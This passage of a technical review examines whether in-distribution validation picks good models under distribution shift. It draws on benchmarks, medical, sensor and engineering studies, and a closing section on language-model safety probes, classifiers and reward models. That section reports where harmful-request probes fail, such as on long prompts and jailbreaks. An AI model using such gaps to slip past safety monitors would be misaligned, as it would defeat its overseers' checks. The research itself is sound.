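Teney and colleagues arrange these patterns by how severe the shift is. Most of the examples below come from an earlier study by Wenzel and colleagues (2022), who found no cases where accuracy under shift fell as in-distribution accuracy rose.

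| Pattern | Example | Effect on in-distribution validation |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | DomainNet, clip art to sketches | Ranks the candidates well |
| Vertical line | PACS, sketches to photographs | Cannot separate the candidates |
| Falling line | Tissue slides, within one pretrained network | Favours the worse candidates |
| Low horizontal line | DomainNet, infographics to quick drawings | Matters little, because every candidate does badly |

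Teney and colleagues also trained models with ordinary methods on five other datasets and report inverse correlations between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on four. In one, a small language model sorted abstracts of research papers into 172 subject categories, with the training and test papers coming from different periods. The checkpoints with the highest in-distribution accuracy were clearly not the most accurate on papers from the test period. This is good evidence because the shift is natural and the models were trained with ordinary methods.

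The results on Waterbirds and CivilComments add less because they compare overall accuracy with worst-group accuracy, and the loss from selecting by overall accuracy was already well known. On a set of yearbook portraits, in-distribution accuracy and accuracy under shift mostly rose together, with a small trade-off among the most accurate checkpoints. As in the shortlist example, those are the checkpoints a developer would be choosing from. The two scores also mostly rose together on hospital records, where the task was to predict whether a patient would soon be readmitted.

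*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that label errors combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make in-distribution accuracy negatively correlated with accuracy under shift. The paper proves a lower bound on target error for linear classifiers under these conditions. Shortcuts can worsen the problem by keeping a model from learning the more complex features it should learn.

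### Benchmarks that cannot reveal shortcuts

In-distribution accuracy can predict accuracy under shift even when models rely on a shortcut, because the shortcut may still work on the shifted data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the patients with collapsed lungs already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to detect the tube. If a second hospital also takes most of its X-rays after treatment, the model will do well there too, and testing on that hospital's data will not expose the problem.

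Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, call a benchmark misspecified if it shows accuracy on the line. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on shortcuts, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a 2024 workshop paper by three of the same researchers, explains that one condition requires the shortcut's link to the label to reverse in the target domain or become weak enough relative to noise.

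Slightly weakening the shortcut is not enough. In the coloured digits, shape is right 75% of the time, so if a benchmark lowered colour's reliability from 85% in training to 80% on the target, a model that used colour would still score higher than one that used shape.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that most still show accuracy on the line. Three standard splits fall in this category, based on correlations from a related study described below: PACS with sketches as the target (0.81), Terra Incognita with one camera site as the target (0.89), and chest X-rays from several hospital systems with another system as the target (0.86).

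This weakens one argument for in-distribution validation. Its good results in DomainBed may come partly from target domains where shortcuts still work. On Colored MNIST, where the shortcut reverses, it chose a model with 10% accuracy. But a benchmark that is misspecified for testing shortcuts can still be a realistic sample of the shifts a developer will meet. If the real target preserves the shortcut, in-distribution validation will work there too. Keeping only benchmarks where in-distribution accuracy does not predict accuracy under shift would make failures look more common than they are.

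Label noise or large differences between training seeds can also break the linear trend between in-distribution and shifted accuracy, so the lack of a trend does not prove that a test is good. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that change the relation between features and labels. According to Stanford HAI, they also advise considering other selection criteria when the available evaluations do not reflect the intended use.

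### Subsets where better models do worse

The related study looks inside the target data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, ask whether a rising line over a whole target can hide a large set of examples on which the line falls. Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the source domains and measure their in-distribution accuracy.
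2. Record which target examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Fix a subset size S, and search for the S target examples that give the lowest correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the subset.
4. Recompute the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

There are far too many subsets to try them all. OODSelect instead gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise

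correlation(in-distribution accuracy, weighted target accuracy) + λ(S − sum of weights)²

The second term keeps the total weight close to S. The table lists the largest subsets on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

| Target | Examples | Largest inverse subset | Share | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | 1,800 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | 710 |
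| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | 944 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | 4,200 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | 944 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 2,980 |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 2,804 |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole target and −0.60 on the subset. The subset made up more than half of the data only on the chest X-rays, and it was tiny on PACS. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also use loose thresholds compared with the lines reported in 2021. They count any correlation above 0.3 as "accuracy on the line", which corresponds to an R² of 0.09.

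### Could the search create the effect?

Removing some of the target examples can easily reverse the ranking of two fixed models, even if neither relies on a shortcut. Suppose model A is better in-distribution than model B and also better on 1,000 target examples, with 800 correct answers to B's 700. Both are right on 620 examples, only A on 180, only B on 80, and neither on 120. Removing the 180 that only A gets right leaves 820 examples, or 82% of the target, on which A scores 75.6% and B 85.4%.

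Testing on new models is therefore the most important control. If A's and B's mistakes were mostly accidental, other models would not repeat them and the reversal would disappear. The reversal persisted, although it was weaker when the search and the test used different architecture families. Rank correlations gave similar results, so a few unusual models did not cause the reversal. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the most often misclassified examples had correlations near zero, which suggests that OODSelect finds something other than general difficulty.

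That last control doesn't fully exclude wrong labels. In a two-class task, a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong on every mislabelled example, so better models do worse on these examples, and new models would show the same pattern. Wrong labels are a less likely explanation given another result from Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, who tested vision-language models, which can classify images without training on the source domains. For these models, the weakest correlation on each dataset between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples ranged from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on the tissue slides. If most of the selected examples had wrong labels, better vision-language models should have done worse on them too. The reversal seems to depend on what models learn from the source domains, as it would if they learned a shortcut.

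The possible shortcut is mostly unidentified. In the selected chest X-rays, 68% of patients had one class of pleural condition, compared with 61% in the whole target, while the share with no finding was nearly the same. Descriptions generated by language and vision models were too inconsistent to explain the subsets of ordinary photographs.

The correlation also shows whether accuracy rises or falls, but not by how much. Suppose target accuracy rises by half a point overall for each point of in-distribution accuracy. This could happen if accuracy fell by a tenth of a point on 77% of the examples and rose by about 2.5 points on the rest. The correlation on the 77% could then be strongly negative even though the choice of model made almost no difference to accuracy there.

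OODSelect needs target labels, so a developer can't use it to choose a model for an unseen target. It shows that in-distribution validation would be misleading for some mixtures of real target examples, but a search algorithm selected those mixtures, and no hospital receives exactly that set of patients. The published conference abstract claims only that aggregation can produce the positive correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy under shift, while an earlier version said that it often does.

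### Predicting target accuracy without target labels

A developer who has unlabelled examples from the target can try to check whether the linear relationship between in-distribution and target accuracy holds there. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) does this by measuring how often pairs of models give the same answer, right or wrong, which requires no labels. Earlier work had found that disagreement between two networks trained with different seeds closely tracks their in-distribution error if the averaged predictions of such networks are well calibrated.

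The method measures how often each pair of models agrees on in-distribution data and on the target, and fits a line to those rates on probit axes. When the models' accuracies lie on a line, their agreement rates tend to lie on nearly the same line. The developer can then predict each model's target accuracy by applying the slope and intercept of the agreement line to its in-distribution accuracy on the probit scale. For example, with a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.2, the predicted target accuracy is 87% for a model with 95% in-distribution accuracy and 80% for one with 90%.

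In this simple form, the predictions always rank models in the same order as in-distribution accuracy. They help a developer decide whether any candidate is good enough for the target, but not which one to choose. The fit of the agreement line is perhaps more useful for selection, since a poor fit is a sign that the in-distribution ranking may not hold under shift.

A good fit can be misleading. In the artificial signals from *WOODS*, two models that use only the low frequency agree on every target example, but both are right on only 10% of them. Agreement cannot detect a change in how the inputs relate to the labels, and neither can importance weighting, which failed on the same signals.

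*ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten algorithms for predicting accuracy under shift, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted test sets. The algorithms worked on some kinds of shift, such as artificial image corruptions, but none was reliable across the more complex shifts that occur in practice. Choosing between models by their predicted accuracy is harder than predicting accuracy, because an error of two points may be acceptable in a prediction but can easily reverse the order of two candidates that are one point apart.

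## Case studies from medicine, sensing, engineering and language models

Many benchmark shifts are artificial, like the coloured digits, or unlikely in practice, like a change from photographs to sketches. Applied studies test models on shifts that developers face, such as a new hospital, a phone carried in a different place or an air-quality sensor's first winter. But most of these studies cover only a few domains, and researchers rarely repeat them on new data, so a difference between two selection rules may be specific to one hospital or one phone.

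### A separate validation hospital

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) compared in-distribution validation with a separate validation domain on two kinds of hospital data. One task was to predict in-hospital death from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care. The models trained on patients from the US Midwest, West and Northeast, and the target was the South. The separate validation domain was 1,846 patients from hospitals with no recorded region. The other task was to make diagnoses from chest X-rays, with two collections for training, a third as the validation domain and a fourth as the target.

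For each of eight training methods, including ERM, group DRO and IRM, the researchers tried ten random hyperparameter settings, applied both selection rules and repeated the whole procedure five times. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

They also added shortcuts to the data. One was an extra feature that copied the outcome with some errors. In its strongest form, it was right for 100%, 90% and 80% of patients in the three training regions, 50% in the validation hospitals and 10% in the South. Another linked recorded weight to the outcome in the training regions, with no link in the validation hospitals and a reversed link in the South. For a third, the researchers discarded patients until 60% to 80% of the men in the training regions had died, but only 5% to 15% of the women. Death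 rates were equal in the validation hospitals and higher for women in the South. The X-ray data had a milder version of this gender bias.

The table gives AUROC on the target for ERM and for the average of all eight methods. "Pooled" means in-distribution validation, and "separate" means the validation domain.

| Data | ERM, pooled | ERM, separate | All eight, pooled | All eight, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
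| Intensive care, unmodified | 0.879 | 0.871 | 0.870 | 0.862 |
| X-rays, eight diagnoses, unmodified | 0.862 | 0.845 | 0.840 | 0.834 |
| X-rays, pneumonia, unmodified | 0.718 | 0.697 | 0.699 | 0.689 |
| Intensive care, strong copied outcome | 0.305 | 0.678 | 0.353 | 0.685 |
| Intensive care, medium copied outcome | 0.694 | 0.697 | 0.696 | 0.718 |
| Intensive care, weak copied outcome | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.863 | 0.860 |
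| Intensive care, strong link to weight | 0.209 | 0.492 | 0.206 | 0.458 |
| Intensive care, gender bias | 0.766 | 0.778 | 0.765 | 0.771 |
| X-rays, pneumonia, gender bias | 0.640 | 0.624 | 0.621 | 0.637 |

The validation domain helped greatly against the two strong shortcuts, because a model that relied on them would do badly in the validation hospitals. It made no difference for ERM when the copied outcome was a weak shortcut. The copy was then right for 60%, 50% and 40% of patients in the training regions, so it was almost useless in the pooled data and both selection rules could pick good models.

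Better selection did not produce a good model in the hardest cases. With the strong copied outcome, ERM reached 0.678, compared with 0.871 when it trained without that feature. With the strong link to weight, selecting on the validation domain only raised ERM from far below chance to about chance. Each search tried just ten settings, and perhaps none produced a model that ignored the shortcut.

On the unmodified data, using the validation domain led to a lower AUROC in 19 of 24 comparisons, by a little under 0.01 on average. Most of these differences are smaller than the variation between repetitions. The intensive care data left little room for improvement, because ERM models from the other regions did at least as well in the South as models trained on the South's own patients. The X-rays are a better test because the shift was real. Pneumonia models trained on the target hospital's own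 images scored 0.841, well above ERM's 0.718. Even so, the validation hospital did not help find a better model. It may have been too similar to the training hospitals, since the target was the only one of the four hospitals outside the United States.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately gave the validation domain a shortcut strength between those of the training domains and the target. The large gains therefore show how much a well-placed validation domain can help, but not how often a developer will have one. The comparison also doesn't account for any performance lost by not training on the validation hospital. Zhang and colleagues recommend selecting on the domain or domains closest to where the model will be used.

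### Better checkpoints that source data did not identify

Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, ran more than 410,000 experiments on recognising activities such as walking and climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. One set of tests used six domains from datasets with different users, phones and recording procedures. The other used four positions on the body (shin, thigh, waist and upper arm) as domains. Each domain was the target once.

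Napoli and Borin trained each model for 10,000 steps and scored a checkpoint every 100 steps. The source-only rule chose the checkpoint with the highest mean accuracy on held-out people from the source domains. For comparison, they also found the checkpoint in the same run with the highest target accuracy. They tested combinations of up to three changes to plain ERM: pretraining, an addition to the network and a different training objective. The table gives the mean gain in accuracy over plain ERM, in points, for the ten best combinations on four networks.

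| Shift | Number of changes | Gain with source selection | Gain with oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| New dataset | 1 | 0.82 | 1.42 |
| New dataset | 2 | 2.53 | 3.53 |
| New dataset | 3 | 2.31 | 4.31 |
| New body position | 1 | 1.38 | 3.35 |
| New body position | 2 | 2.14 | 6.48 |
| New body position | 3 | 2.00 | 7.61 |

With three changes, source selection achieved about 53% of the oracle gain on new datasets and 26% on new body positions. The selection method could determine whether the changes seemed worthwhile. On new datasets, the ResNet-SE-5 network scored 1.03 points below plain ERM with source selection but 2.80 points above it with oracle selection.

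A developer cannot get those extra 3.83 points, because finding the best checkpoint requires labelled target data. Some of the oracle gain is probably luck, because it comes from picking the highest of 100 scores. If a run's target accuracy has levelled off and varies between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 100 independent checkpoints would score about 2.5 points above the average. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but it could still account for a large part of the gain.

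The gains with source selection are also optimistic, because Napoli and Borin picked the ten best combinations by target accuracy, which a developer could not do. If the plain ERM baseline kept its source-selected checkpoint in both columns, it too would have improved somewhat with oracle selection.

Source selection achieved a smaller share of the gain where the domains differed more. On a scale from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (perfectly separable), pairs of body positions averaged 0.91 and pairs of datasets 0.81. However, the models for new body positions also had only three source domains instead of five. Napoli and Borin did not try leave-one-domain-out validation within the source domains, so we don't know whether that would have found better checkpoints. When Liu and colleagues used this method to decide when to stop training image models, it barely changed accuracy.

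### Tuning on source data as the shift grows

Lawal and colleagues also tested their prediction-interval methods with no shift and with a soft shift, both milder than the severe, or hard, shifts described earlier. In the soft shift, the target data were concentrated at one end of a variable, such as the age of concrete, but still overlapped with the source data. The hard shift for concrete meant predicting the strength of samples more than 28 days old from younger ones.

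Each method started from default settings and could switch to others that did better on held-out source data. The score rewarded narrow intervals and penalised those that missed the true value. Eight methods, seven datasets and five seeds gave 280 comparisons for each level of shift.

| Test data | Rank correlation between validation gain and test gain | Tuned settings beat the defaults |
|---|---|---|
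| No shift | 0.33 | 59% |
| Soft shift | 0.40 | 58% |
| Hard shift | 0.04 | 49% |

The gains carried over moderately well when the source covered the target's range, but not under the hard shift, where large effects in both directions are obscured by averaging. One method uses a Gaussian process, whose kernel determines how quickly predictions at two inputs become unrelated as the inputs move apart. Its intervals should cover 95% of true values. Tuning the kernel cut coverage from 100% to 54% on data from a ship's gas turbine, where the target speeds were higher than any in training. The same kind of change raised coverage from 25% to 72% for buildings with larger windows than any in training.

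The kernel controls what the model predicts far from its data, and examples from inside the source range contain almost no information about how good those predictions are. Importance-weighted cross-validation fails for the same reason. A developer could imitate the expected shift within the source, for example by training on concrete up to 14 days old and validating on concrete aged 14 to 28 days. Lawal and colleagues recommend evaluating along the variable that will change in use, but they did not test whether tuning on such a split helps.

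Validation data can also be too easy even without a shift. One of the seven datasets has many measurements from each jet engine. When Lawal and colleagues set the interval widths on measurements from engines the model had already seen, coverage on new engines was 2 to 6 points lower than when they set aside whole engines. Developers who choose models by in-distribution validation should likewise keep all the data from one machine or patient on the same side of the split.

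### Safety classifiers and probes for language models

Developers of language models use classifiers to detect harmful requests. Some are probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. A developer has to choose which layer to use, the type of probe and often the training seed. No published study appears to compare selection by in-distribution, held-out-domain and worst-domain performance on the same probes, safety classifiers or reward models, so the evidence on these systems is indirect.

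Researchers currently select models in different ways. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes choosing among 32 layers by cross-validation on the training data, then testing on shifted datasets. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), researchers trained 480 probes, one at each of 80 layers for each of six datasets. For each training dataset, they kept the probe with the highest AUROC on a single separate dataset.

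Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much ordinary cross-validation can overstate the performance of probes that detect malicious prompts, using 17 datasets. When the training data included examples from every dataset, AUROC was above 0.99 for all four language models tested. When Fomin left out one dataset at a time, AUROC fell to between 0.83 and 0.92. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe can do well in cross-validation by recognising which dataset a prompt came from.

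Fomin compared three classifiers on one language model, testing each on every left-out dataset. Logistic regression on the activations had the highest mean accuracy, 80.6% against 79.7% for a small neural network, but the neural network had the higher minimum, 44.8% against 42.8%. Both minimums come from the same dataset of 400 prompts, so choosing between the two by worst-domain accuracy would depend on a difference of eight prompts.

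No single combination of layer and prompt position worked best for every dataset. Taking the activations from a later position raised accuracy on one dataset from 43% to 65% but lowered it on another from 71% to 29%. *Latent Undertow* (2026) repeated the leave-one-dataset-out test with 29 datasets and also found that results depended much more on which dataset was left out than on the type of probe. The standard deviation of accuracy was 25 to 30 points across left-out datasets, compared with about 1 point across the folds of ordinary cross-validation. A developer with two or three held-out datasets could therefore get a very misleading estimate of performance on the next one.

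In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) come closest to selecting models on one shift and testing them on others. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. For each type of probe, they trained 100 versions with different random seeds and kept the one with the lowest error on a validation set of short prompts, where a false alarm on an ordinary request counted ten times as much as a missed attack. The harmless validation prompts came from a different Google service than those used in training. The test sets added other shifts, including very long prompts and jailbreaks, which are prompts altered to get past safeguards.

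The chosen seed had a test loss 0.008 lower on average than the seed with the median validation loss, but the median improvement across probe types was only 0.003. The best seed on the test data was often much better than the chosen one. The type of probe mattered more, since median seeds had a test loss of 0.025 for the best type and 0.064 for a simple linear probe. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data might bring the chosen seed closer to the best one. They did not try choosing seeds on unshifted data, so it is unclear whether the shift in the validation set helped.

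The validation set contained no long prompts, so it could not have revealed that some probes failed badly on them. One type missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones, and the linear probe missed 14% and 99%, respectively. Kramár and colleagues chose a type of probe after comparing test results, so only their choice of seed shows how well validation carries over to new shifts.

Results for classifiers that work directly on text are mixed. *Baszta* (2026), on a Polish safety classifier, reports two changes to training that raised the validation score but lowered the score on shifted data. Selecting by validation score would have picked the system that did worst on the shifted data. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), by contrast, the checkpoint chosen on validation data was nearly as good as the best one. On a test set from a different source, its F1 score, which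 combines precision and the share of harmful prompts found, was 0.0002 lower than the best checkpoint's. The largest gap on any of six tasks was 0.019.

### Reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model or pick the best of several answers. Most reward models learn from pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained large reward models on labels from smaller ones, then tested them on preference datasets with different prompts and annotators. They compared several training methods, and some of the results would mislead a developer who selected by in-distribution accuracy. Such a developer would have rejected one method because it made the large model 15.7 points less accurate than the small one on the training dataset, even though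 it made the large model 10.0 and 6.3 points more accurate on two other datasets.

The best model can also depend on which shift the developer holds out. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares explicit reward models, which add a scoring layer to a language model, with implicit ones, which derive the score from the probabilities the language model gives to an answer. The implicit models did worse when the wording of answers changed, but did as well or better when the subject changed. A validation set with only one of these shifts could favour the wrong type of reward model.

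*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) reports a more favourable result for in-distribution validation. The researchers ranked three kinds of reward model by how well they predicted held-out preferences, and again by how well they picked the best of many answers from language models whose output differed from the training data. The two rankings were identical when there were enough answers to choose from, but two unrelated rankings of three items would match one time in six.

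*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark covering several subjects, found that its accuracy scores were a good guide for choosing a reward model to pick the best of several answers. The scores were not sufficient for choosing one for reinforcement learning, because the result also depended on the developer's training setup. The researchers advise developers to use the top model's recipe to train a reward model in their own setup, instead of using the published checkpoint.
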